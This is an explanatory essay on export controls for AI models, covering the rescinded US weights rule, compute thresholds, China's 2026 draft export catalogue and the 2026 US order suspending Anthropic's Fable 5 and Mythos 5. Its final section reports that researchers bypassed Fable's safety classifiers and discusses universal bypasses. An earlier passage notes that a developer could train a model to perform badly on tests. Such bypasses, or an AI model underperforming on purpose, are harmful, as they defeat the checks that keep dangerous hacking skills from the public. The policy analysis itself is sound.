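If the American subsidiary of a company based outside the listed countries rented computing power to train a covered model, the US cloud provider was also supposed to ask whether the customer meant to send the weights abroad. A provider that ignored this warning sign could be liable for helping to break the law.

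### Models trained abroad

BIS extended the foreign direct product rule, which already covered chips made in Taiwan, to models trained outside the United States. It treated a data centre as a factory and the controlled chips inside it as the factory's machinery. If a foreign developer used such chips to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the weights came under US export law wherever they were sent. They remained controlled even if the model was later fine-tuned on uncontrolled chips.

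BIS maintained that nobody could train a model of that size without advanced chips, so in principle the rule applied to almost every frontier developer in the world. Enforcing it would have been harder, partly because model weights can be sent abroad as a file without passing through customs. Nuclear suppliers also set conditions on what a buyer makes with their equipment, but the buyer's government accepts those conditions before delivery and IAEA inspectors can check them. BIS had no such agreement with the foreign governments concerned and no inspectors in those countries' data centres.

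### The withdrawal

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in a press release that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply it. BIS promised to publish a formal rescission and, later, a replacement. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (June 2026) still described the rule as subject to a policy of non-enforcement.

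None of these reasons dealt with the control on weights specifically. The complaint about second-tier status was mainly about the framework's chip quotas for individual countries, and entry 4E091 was dropped along with them.

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, blame the choice of measure. They argue that the US government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, so officials could drop a threshold as priorities changed without having to show that the danger had gone. Their argument fairly describes the press release, which did not mention weapons. But a better definition probably would not have saved the rule, because new administrations often discard their predecessors' rules.

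### Why the drafters counted operations

The 10²⁶ threshold came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than that number of operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the leading model of the time, took about 2 × 10²⁵, so the order was aimed at models that did not yet exist.

Gupta and Reddie trace the idea that more computing produces better models through work at Baidu and then at OpenAI, whose researchers found that performance improved predictably as they increased a model's size, training data and compute together. The relationship is a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute reduces a model's prediction error by roughly the same proportion. Later research on the Chinchilla models showed how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training data.

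For a standard language model, a rough formula gives the operations needed for the main training run:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text)

Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the two numbers together, and then by 6, gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold. Meta could have done this calculation before training began.

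Training compute appealed to regulators mainly because it is known early. BIS called it "a reasonable proxy" for performance and pointed out that developers set a compute budget at the start. A government can therefore know that a model will be large months before anyone can test it. The figure is also hard to fake, because a big training run leaves purchase records, electricity bills and often cloud invoices. A test score is easier to manipulate, since a developer could train a model to do badly on the test. BIS accepted that better measures might appear and committed to considering them.

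### The debate in 2024

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that training compute was the most suitable available measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve closer attention, because it correlates with capability, developers can calculate it early, and outsiders can verify it. But they wanted it used only as a first filter. A model above the threshold would trigger notification and testing, and the test results would help decide what precautions it needed.

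The executive order fits that description fairly well, since its main consequence was a duty to report. Entry 4E091 fits it less well, because compute determined whether BIS would apply a presumption of denial to an export. The entry required no test of whether the model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and it used benchmarks only in the comparison with open models. Heim and Koessler's paper therefore gives good support for counting operations but weaker support for how BIS used the count.

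Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, criticized compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that nobody could predict well which abilities would appear at which scale. Developers were already improving models through techniques that added little to total training compute. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changed and combining them with other measures of risk.

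Gupta and Reddie go further, pointing to small specialised systems that a compute threshold will never catch. Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of parameters on hardware about 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200. A Chinese dataset called Zhousidun is designed to train software to identify radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers. These are real weapons uses, but entry 4E091 was aimed at general models that give non-experts dangerous skills. The examples show that the entry would have covered only part of the military uses of AI, but not that it set the wrong threshold for general models.

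Lawmakers continued to set thresholds based on compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but developers can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. California adopted 10²⁶ in its frontier AI law of September 2025, and China's draft export list of October 2026 uses the same figure. The European and Californian laws mostly require developers to disclose information and manage risks, which is close to what Heim and Koessler had recommended.

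### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Hooker's warning soon had a prominent example. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 was clearly the better model, especially at mathematics and programming, but Epoch AI concluded in September that it had probably taken less compute to train. This is an informed estimate, because OpenAI had not published the training compute of either model.

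Epoch attributed this to a change in how OpenAI used its compute. Until 2024, developers put nearly all their compute into the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI then found that it could get large improvements more cheaply from reinforcement learning after that run. This was faster with a smaller model than with one as large as GPT-4.5, and OpenAI was under commercial pressure to release something soon.

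If entry 4E091 had still been in force, OpenAI might have needed a licence to send GPT-4.5 to an Indian company's data centre, but not to send GPT-5, the stronger model. This would have happened if GPT-4.5 was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and GPT-5 with fewer. If both were above that limit, both would have needed a licence. Regulators usually update this kind of control by raising the limit, which here would have released GPT-5 first, even though it was the better model.

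Epoch thought the reversal would be temporary. It expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was building much larger data centres and could not keep getting such gains from reinforcement learning with so little compute. If so, compute may still be a decent guide when comparing models released several years apart. But an export control has to classify each model when a company wants to ship it, and GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 came out only six months apart.

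### Gaining skill without crossing the line

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a proof or code that must pass tests. Training then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. BIS counted this training, because its total included all later training, but a model can improve a great deal this way with comparatively few extra operations. A developer could also have argued that generating the enormous number of attempts was collecting training data, which BIS had left out of the total.

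A model can also do better if it spends longer on each question, for example by writing out many pages of intermediate reasoning, or by trying a problem 50 times and choosing the best answer. This uses computing power when someone runs the model, not during training, so it adds nothing to the count of training compute. The same weights therefore become more capable when their owner has more chips. That partly supports the case for export controls, because a thief without many chips would get less out of a stolen model.

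Tools add skill in a similar way. With a command line, a model can run its own code, read the error messages and try again, which makes it much better at finding flaws in software. Anyone with the weights can add such tools years later without changing the number of operations used in training.

### Enrichment level and training compute

Nuclear controls can rely on parameters that do not shift in this way. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched if it contains at least 20% uranium-235. At about 93%, a bare sphere weighing around 50 kg can sustain an explosive chain reaction. At 20% it would take several hundred kilograms, which is impractical for a weapon, and ordinary reactor fuel at 3–5% cannot explode like a bomb. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also uses physical thresholds for dual-use equipment. It lists certain frequency changers, which control the speed of motors, if they run at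 600 hertz or more, because centrifuges that enrich uranium must spin extremely fast.

The closest nuclear counterpart to training compute is the separative work unit, which measures the effort of enriching uranium. Enriching enough natural uranium to weapon grade for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 of these units. Better centrifuges have made each unit cheaper, but a bomb still takes about the same number, which depends on how much uranium-235 has to be concentrated and how far. AI has no such fixed quantity, because better algorithms keep reducing the operations needed for a given skill.

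Inspectors do not have to rely on effort, because they can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample. The equivalent for AI would be to test what a model can do. Gupta and Reddie propose this, with benchmarks that experts keep up to date and a definition of weaponisation based on a system's capabilities and intended use. But unlike a uranium sample's enrichment, a model's score depends on how much reasoning time and which tools the tester allows. Testers also can't test a model until it has been trained, and by then the weights that BIS wanted to control already exist.

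## China's draft export list for AI, October 2026

China proposed its own control on model weights in October 2026. On the 16th, the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The ministries defined AI technologies partly by the American figure of 10²⁶ operations, and also by a model's size, its place in world rankings, the data behind it and the tasks it can do.

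### The catalogue and the registration duty

China has kept the catalogue since 2001. One part lists technologies that nobody may export, and a much longer part lists those that need a licence, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation from a Georgetown University research centre. Recent additions mostly came from industries that China leads, such as rare-earth processing and lithium batteries. AI had already appeared in 2020, when Beijing added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless it sold its US business.

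The new draft has 14 bans and 26 licence requirements. Of these, 6 bans and 17 licence requirements concern AI, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a note from the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (JT&N). The AI entries cover models, agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision), the design of advanced processors and memory, and methods for linking more than 10,000 AI chips into one cluster.

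The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026), a Russian report from late October, cited a Reuters source who thought approval could come by the end of the year. As of late November there was no public sign of a final version, so the bans and licence requirements were still proposals.

The registration duty, however, took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with the commerce ministry before it exports any of the 40 technologies, and must register exports already under way. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner. The ministry can add other cases by notice.

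The rule on foreign owners seems to respond to a recent case. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent start-up that had moved to Singapore, and Chinese authorities forced the companies to reverse the deal after a security review. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, points out that under the draft a similar sale would need an export licence, even if the company had already moved its headquarters. The sale would count as an export even if no weights crossed a border.

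ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with a temporary registration system, and thinks Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. The registration form also covers exports that involve no contract, which may include open-weight releases and code that a company shares with its own foreign offices.

### One test or all three

The entry with the widest reach over frontier models controls their "core technology". This includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), source code, architecture, and methods for training the model or running it faster. The draft has three tests for which models are powerful enough:

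- The developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train the model.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters.
- The model ranks in the world's top ten on one of several measures.

Press accounts disagreed about how these tests fit together. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times, described the entry as covering models that are trained on "important data" and also pass the size or ranking test. On that reading, a huge model trained only on ordinary web text would need no licence. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) relayed a South China Morning Post account in which models trained on important data and models over the thresholds are separate categories.

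The annex to the announcement supports the South China Morning Post version. JT&N, working from the annex, writes that meeting any one of the three tests can bring a model under control. The draft also exempts some models that contain very little important data, but JT&N notes that this exemption applies only to the entry on training data. An exempt model can still need a licence under the core-technology entry, which would be impossible if that entry covered only models trained on important data. ChinaTalk and the law firm Akin (*New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions*, 2026) read the thresholds the same way.

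### Compute and size

No Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 is known to reach the compute threshold. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's estimates, puts the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. American chip controls probably help keep them that small. The compute test adds nothing to the list for now, but it would begin to matter if Chinese developers got more chips.

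The size test covers some existing models. ChinaTalk lists four with more than two trillion parameters: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai have no models that large, but all have models near or above one trillion, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to pass two trillion. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

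A model can be this large and still fall well below the compute threshold because of a design called mixture of experts. Developers divide the model into many sections, and only a few of them work on any one token. The rough formula for training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) then counts only the active parameters. Going by Alibaba's naming convention, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which about 95 billion are active at a time. Suppose Alibaba had trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3.1:

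- With all the parameters active, training would take 6 × 2.4 trillion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations, over twice the threshold.
- With 95 billion active, it would take 6 × 95 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 8.9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

ChinaTalk therefore considers total parameters a much better guide than compute to which Chinese models are most capable. The parameter count is also easy to check, because anyone with the weights can calculate it, while an official needs the developer's records to determine the training compute.

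But developers choose how many parameters a model has, so a company can avoid the licence by building one with 1.9 trillion, as Nvidia built the H20 to stay just under the American chip limits. It may lose little by doing so, since a smaller model with more training can outperform a larger one. The size test can also cover mediocre models, because a developer with limited computing power may not have enough to train a very large model well.

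### World rank

The ranking test counts places in public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations and large industry platforms, Chinese or foreign. The measures include overall performance, specialised skills, safety, training efficiency, the number of user requests worldwide and "others". The draft names no organisation whose ranking is decisive. ChinaTalk notes that ranking bodies use different tests and often disagree, and that a top-ten place in one narrow ranking could be enough.

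Under the popularity test, any DeepSeek model that ranked among the ten most used in the world would need a licence for its core technology, even though DeepSeek's models are below the compute and size thresholds. Popularity often reflects price, so the test could also cover a cheap model of middling ability. Efficient training may itself help a model rank highly, so a model that avoids the compute test because its developer used few operations could still need a licence.

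A relative test has one advantage over the American chip limits. It adjusts as the field advances, so officials do not have to revise it.

The same flexibility makes the rule hard to plan around. According to Akin, the rank that matters is the one at the time of export. A Chinese company might sign a contract to deliver a model that ranks eleventh, then need a licence for the same model on the delivery date because a rival's model has dropped out of the rankings. A restricted model could also become free to export, without being changed, because three American companies released better ones that month. There may also be a gap for new models, since a model delivered privately before any outsider has tested it has no public rank.

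Rank is also a poor measure of danger. If the whole field improves, next year's eleventh-ranked model may be better at writing malware than this year's leader, yet its developer could export it without a licence. Nuclear suppliers list more than the ten best centrifuges, because mediocre ones can also enrich uranium.

### Training data

Some entries classify models by their training data rather than their abilities. The draft would ban the export of models that companies train on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law, and then offer as services. Models trained on "important data" would need a licence. China's internet regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

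This entry does not cover a model trained on important data if anyone could lawfully obtain that data in public. It also does not cover a model if important data made up no more than 0.1% of the training data, provided that the data did not substantially improve the model's ability to help develop core technology in its field, the developer took security measures, and the model does not reproduce the data in its answers.

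These conditions matter because 0.1% of a modern training set is a lot of text. If officials measure the share in tokens, 0.1% of Llama 3.1's training data would be 15.6 billion tokens, or more than 100,000 books. A hospital's records or a set of military maps could fit within that share many times over.

JT&N notes that a company that has kept the original data in China might still need a licence to send out the weights, because the ministries treat the model as carrying information from the data. Nuclear suppliers similarly require plutonium made in a safeguarded reactor to stay under safeguards. But inspectors can sample plutonium and compare it with the reactor's records. Officials cannot reliably tell from the weights which documents a developer trained the model on, so they would largely have to trust the developer's account.

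### Entries defined by function

Other entries describe what a system does. The draft would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code and changes it to evade detection, if it meets set performance levels and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. AI that helps people find software flaws would need a licence if it reaches specified benchmarks. Detectors of AI-generated media would need one if they score at least 98% on both accuracy and recall (the share of fakes caught). High-performing translation tools for Chinese and minority languages would also need a licence.

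A definition by function comes closest to the harm that officials want to prevent. It also does not depend on how much compute a developer used, so a small, efficient hacking tool is still covered. But attackers and defenders often perform the same function. For example, a security team looks for flaws in its own software in much the way a criminal does.

Governments ran into this problem in 2013 with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinates export controls on arms and dual-use goods. Companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against journalists and dissidents, and members agreed to control its export. They defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections to take data, alter it or run someone else's instructions.

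Members tried to keep the entry narrow. They listed the systems that create, deliver or control intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself, so that people with infected computers would not become exporters. The main difficulty was that "technology" in export law includes technical information. Researchers often write a working attack to show a manufacturer that a flaw is real. An American who emailed such an attack to a German manufacturer would be exporting technology for developing intrusion software.

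When BIS proposed a rule to apply the entry in May 2015, security companies and researchers objected. Google expected to need thousands of export licences, perhaps tens of thousands. Because of the legal risk, HP withdrew that autumn from a hacking contest in Japan where competitors demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can fix them. BIS dropped its proposal, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted flaw disclosure and cyberattack response from the controls on technology, and limited the entry on control systems to those that command intrusion software. The American rule took effect in March 2022.

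The Wassenaar members fixed the wording by adding who was sharing the information and why, because a description of the software could not separate researchers from spyware companies. The Chinese draft avoids part of this problem because products made with listed technologies are exempt, according to the commerce ministry's question-and-answer page, which IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces. The entry therefore covers an AI tool that finds software flaws, but probably not a report of a flaw the tool found. Chinese law already restricts sending information about undisclosed flaws abroad to anyone except the product's maker.

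A Chinese company may still need a licence to sell a defensive scanner to a foreign bank, and so might a team that shares its tool privately with colleagues abroad. JT&N notes that the ministries chose to license exports of flaw-finding AI rather than ban them because defenders use it too. Officials must then decide which buyers are defenders.

General-purpose models make function-based entries harder to apply. Wassenaar's entry covered systems "specially designed" for intrusion software, much as the nuclear treaty covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making fissile material. People rarely build a centrifuge cascade for enriching uranium unintentionally, but a developer can make a chatbot good at finding software flaws without intending to, by training it on programming in general.

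The draft uses different tests to decide which AI systems it covers. Its ban on agents for sensitive settings applies only to agents mainly for those settings, so a general agent is exempt even if it would work well there. The flaw-finding entry relies on benchmarks, so it could cover a general model that wasn't built for security work. JT&N warns companies not to classify a product by its name or marketing.

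### Hosted access and published technology

Under the ministry's definition, a restricted technology has to move from inside China to outside it to count as an export. The table shows how this would apply to a model that passes one of the three tests, leaving aside any separate ban.

| What a company does with a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Serves foreign customers through an app, a website or a connection to their own software | Not a controlled export |
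| Puts a lightweight version on a customer's phone or computer | Not a controlled export |
| Runs the model in its own data centre abroad | Controlled, but automatic licensing may apply |
| Gives a foreign customer the weights to run | Controlled, even if the company keeps the intellectual property |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Automatic licensing and similar measures |
| Shares weights that are already public | Outside the controls |

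Companies would still have to apply for an automatic licence, but the ministry says that in most cases they could export as soon as they filed the application. JT&N cautions that these arrangements depend on the final rules. The ministry has not defined "lightweight". Developers can shrink a model considerably without losing much of its ability, so the phone exemption could become a large gap in the controls.

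Third-party clouds, such as the Amazon service through which Z.ai offers its models, are a harder case. Putting a restricted model there would count as deployment abroad, and the ministry has promised automatic licensing only for a company's own facilities and others where the risk is "relatively controllable". Since November, a Chinese company renting a large cluster of American chips abroad has also needed its provider to hold a US licence, so using one data centre could require both that licence and Beijing's permission to send the weights there. CNews reports that some developers may have to keep two versions of a model, one for China and one for foreign customers.

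The exemption for published technology covers all 23 AI entries, including the bans. Kimi K3 is large enough to be listed, but Moonshot has already published its weights, so the draft would not restrict them. ChinaTalk thinks this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The exemption would also take a hacking tool off the list once someone published it, which is when the most people could misuse it.

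### Competing accounts of the motive

The commerce ministry says the AI entries are mainly about safety. Its spokesperson said that China wanted AI to remain under human control, and warned that non-state actors could obtain AI that writes malicious code and use it against critical infrastructure. That warning is about proliferation in the ordinary sense, and the proposed ban on malicious-code tools fits it well.

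The core-technology entry fits nonproliferation badly. The draft would not stop a criminal from using a restricted Chinese model through its website or downloading an open-weight one. But a foreign competitor would need Beijing's approval to buy the model's developer or the developer's unpublished training code. The ranking test also makes more sense as a way to protect a lead than to limit harm.

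ChinaTalk says the entries on frontier models, chip design, memory and clusters mainly protect intellectual property, while those on training data, hacking and minority languages mainly protect state security. *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, an OODA Loop brief from the summer before the announcement, supports that reading. It reported that the commerce ministry had asked leading AI companies how to keep Western buyers from acquiring Chinese technology and start-ups. But Beijing may not separate the two motives. ChinaTalk quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping described protecting intellectual property as a matter of national security.

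Others see the list as a bargaining tool. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary that welcomes the draft, argues that the United States controls chips and other hardware while China now leads in applications and manufacturing, so each side has something to withhold. The ministry denies targeting any country.

The bargaining argument is plausible for solar technology, because China dominates that industry, but it is weaker for AI at present. Withholding a product works only if the other side cannot do without it, and American companies have stronger models of their own. Developers who depend on Chinese open-weight models can keep the copies they have, so Beijing's leverage would come from future releases, which it could slow by withdrawing the automatic licences. That possibility worries foreign users. Shivam describes the uncertainty for Indian businesses that build on DeepSeek's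 and Alibaba's models.

Judging by the published text, the model entries seem intended mostly to keep Chinese companies and their unpublished methods in Chinese hands, though a smaller set are real security controls. Licensing decisions will be better evidence of the list's purpose. If officials block foreign takeovers but approve nearly everything else, that would support the view that the entries mainly protect intellectual property. If they refuse American buyers during a trade dispute but approve the same sale to others, that would suggest they are using the controls to bargain.

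The motive affects whether the list could become part of something like the Nuclear Suppliers Group. American and Soviet officials could agree on trigger lists during the Cold War because neither government wanted more nuclear states. China and the United States have both tried to control model weights at a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, but each was largely trying to keep an advantage over the other. Neither has promised to turn away customers the other has refused.

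## The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

China's draft would let foreigners keep using a restricted model over the internet, a kind of use the United States had tried to control four months earlier. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, a leading American AI company, that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both came from an underlying model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the controls, which lasted 18 days, as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

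### From release to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model with different protections. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and was available only to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had set up in April for people who defend computer systems.

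The government then learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's protections. Accounts of what happened next conflict. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass.

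The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic gave foreign nationals access without a licence. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. It could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It later changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data, according to Mondaq, a legal news site.

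On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign staff use the model again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) counted more than 100 US institutions on the list. Mythos came back four days before Fable, although it had fewer protections, presumably because Commerce could approve its users by name.

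A third letter, on 30 June, lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused ordinary programming requests more often. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the company also promised to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on how it releases models, and to disclose malicious use of either model.

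### What still restricts Mythos 5

Accounts from July disagree about how much of the control was still in force. S&P Global (2026) wrote that the government had "partially reversed" the restriction, and The National Law Review wrote that Mythos remained limited to approved US institutions. But the 30 June letter, as quoted by Baran, ended the licence requirement for "the Mythos or Fable models". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also states that the government lifted the controls on both.

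As the July accounts said, few people could use Mythos 5. Anthropic had always restricted it to chosen partners and was still coordinating with the government on which foreign partners to add. Foreign institutions waited until September, when the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the model, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, again only to approved partners.

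The legal control on Mythos 5 ended on 30 June, and Anthropic now decides which customers get the model, in consultation with the US government. Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement. Because such letters are private, outsiders would learn of a new one only if somebody disclosed it.

### A private letter instead of a list entry

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notifies one company that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. BIS does not have to publish a rule or invite comments first. It used the same method in April 2025 to stop Nvidia selling the H20 chip to China.

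Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the export regulations, is an end-use control that applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick gave this risk as his reason.

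Nuclear suppliers aim end-use controls at suspicious buyers, but the June letter applied to every foreign national, including users in Britain and Canada whom nobody suspected. Mayer Brown thinks the fear about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, given the models' reported capabilities, but knows of no precedent for restricting all foreigners on these grounds. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick never explained which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

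The National Law Review points out that entry 4E091, the Biden administration's control on model weights, was still printed in the regulations. But the entry did not cover hosted access, so reviving it would have blocked almost none of Fable's users.

The letter's main advantage was speed. Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, did not have to approve the letter. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis of the danger, he pointed to another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government now made major policy through private letters to single companies.

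Mayer Brown suggests a middle course using 0Y521, the BIS holding category for sensitive items not yet placed on the list. Once officials knew which technical features worried them, they could publish an entry there that would apply the same limits to every developer. Under the June letter, a rival could sell a model with similar capabilities without a licence.

### Hosted access as an export

BIS had long treated both remote use of software and the rental of computing power as outside export law, and had told cloud companies so in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which was meant to give BIS power over remote use.

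Releasing technology to a foreigner can count as an export, as can shipping it abroad. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that a theoretical chance of access is not enough. Fable's users never see its weights or code, so Harvard Law Review finds it a considerable stretch to call a chat with Fable a release of Fable. Commerce could reply that a rival might extract much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing this to compiled software. Engineers can laboriously work out source code from a compiled program, yet the regulations do not treat giving the compiled version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

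Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates three things that Commerce might have been trying to control, and the legal case is different for each.

| Thing controlled | Who would need a licence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign staff who handle them | Would not affect ordinary users |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive information needed for a controlled item, such as an attack tool | The letter named no such answers or items |
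| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS had long treated remote use as outside export law |

Lutnick's letter fits the broadest reading, which has the least support in earlier practice. Rozenshtein thinks the legal framework was at least plausible, and that a ban on all foreign use could be justified as a precaution if Anthropic's filters did not work. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether they did.

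Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers (The Next Web, 2026). A court might have settled that question, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have made the case moot.

### Foreign staff and the models' answers

Lutnick's letter applied the deemed-export rule to anyone inside the United States who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, including Anthropic employees. The legal argument is stronger for employees who can access the weight files than for customers, because those employees receive the technology itself. But Rozenshtein warned that restricting them could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the weakness that had alarmed the government. A longer restriction would make it hard for American AI companies to hire abroad.

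Customers had the same problem on a larger scale. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that sent requests to the two models, since a foreign engineer in Texas might be using Fable through a programming tool without knowing it. A shipping clerk can check the address on a crate, but a company complying with this order would have to know the nationality of everyone whose work passed through its software.

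Some lawyers would control a model's answers instead. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that US law already covers them. Technical data about a weapon is controlled for its content, whether an engineer or a computer produced it. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four American developers with plain questions, without trying to bypass protections. Every model gave information that an expert thought the arms-export rules would probably cover, in at least one category of military equipment. The institute didn't build anything to check that the information was correct.

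If that view of the law is right, the AI company is the exporter because it controls access, and it could be liable even if a user tricked the model. Staff use of early versions, which often have fewer protections, could also cause deemed exports. Universities and defence contractors manage this risk with access records, staff screening and training, and AI companies could do the same, according to Just Security.

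Public use is much harder to manage. An expert may need hours to decide whether one technical answer is controlled, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location. The same answer may need no licence for a Canadian in Canada but require one for a South African in the United States. A model cannot reliably verify either fact about a user, and a company that blocked every doubtful subject would block much of engineering and the sciences.

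Nuclear law offers one precedent for controlling information no matter who produces it. Under the US Atomic Energy Act, data on the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out from public sources. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. This rule covers one narrow subject that few people write about, whereas export lists cover thousands of subjects and millions of people question AI models every day.

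### How dangerous the bypass was

Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and concluded that several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

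If Anthropic's results are right, denying Fable to foreigners kept very little from Chinese or Russian intelligence agencies, which could have used Kimi instead. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result. Still, the government accepted a better classifier and some promises as the remedy, and it would hardly have done so if it thought the danger was as grave as Sacks described.

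A better argument for the order is that the next bypass might give the general public Mythos-level hacking skills, which only Fable's protections kept from them. Anthropic itself thought that somebody would eventually find a universal bypass in any company's model, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. A government that took this seriously might want to act before that happened.

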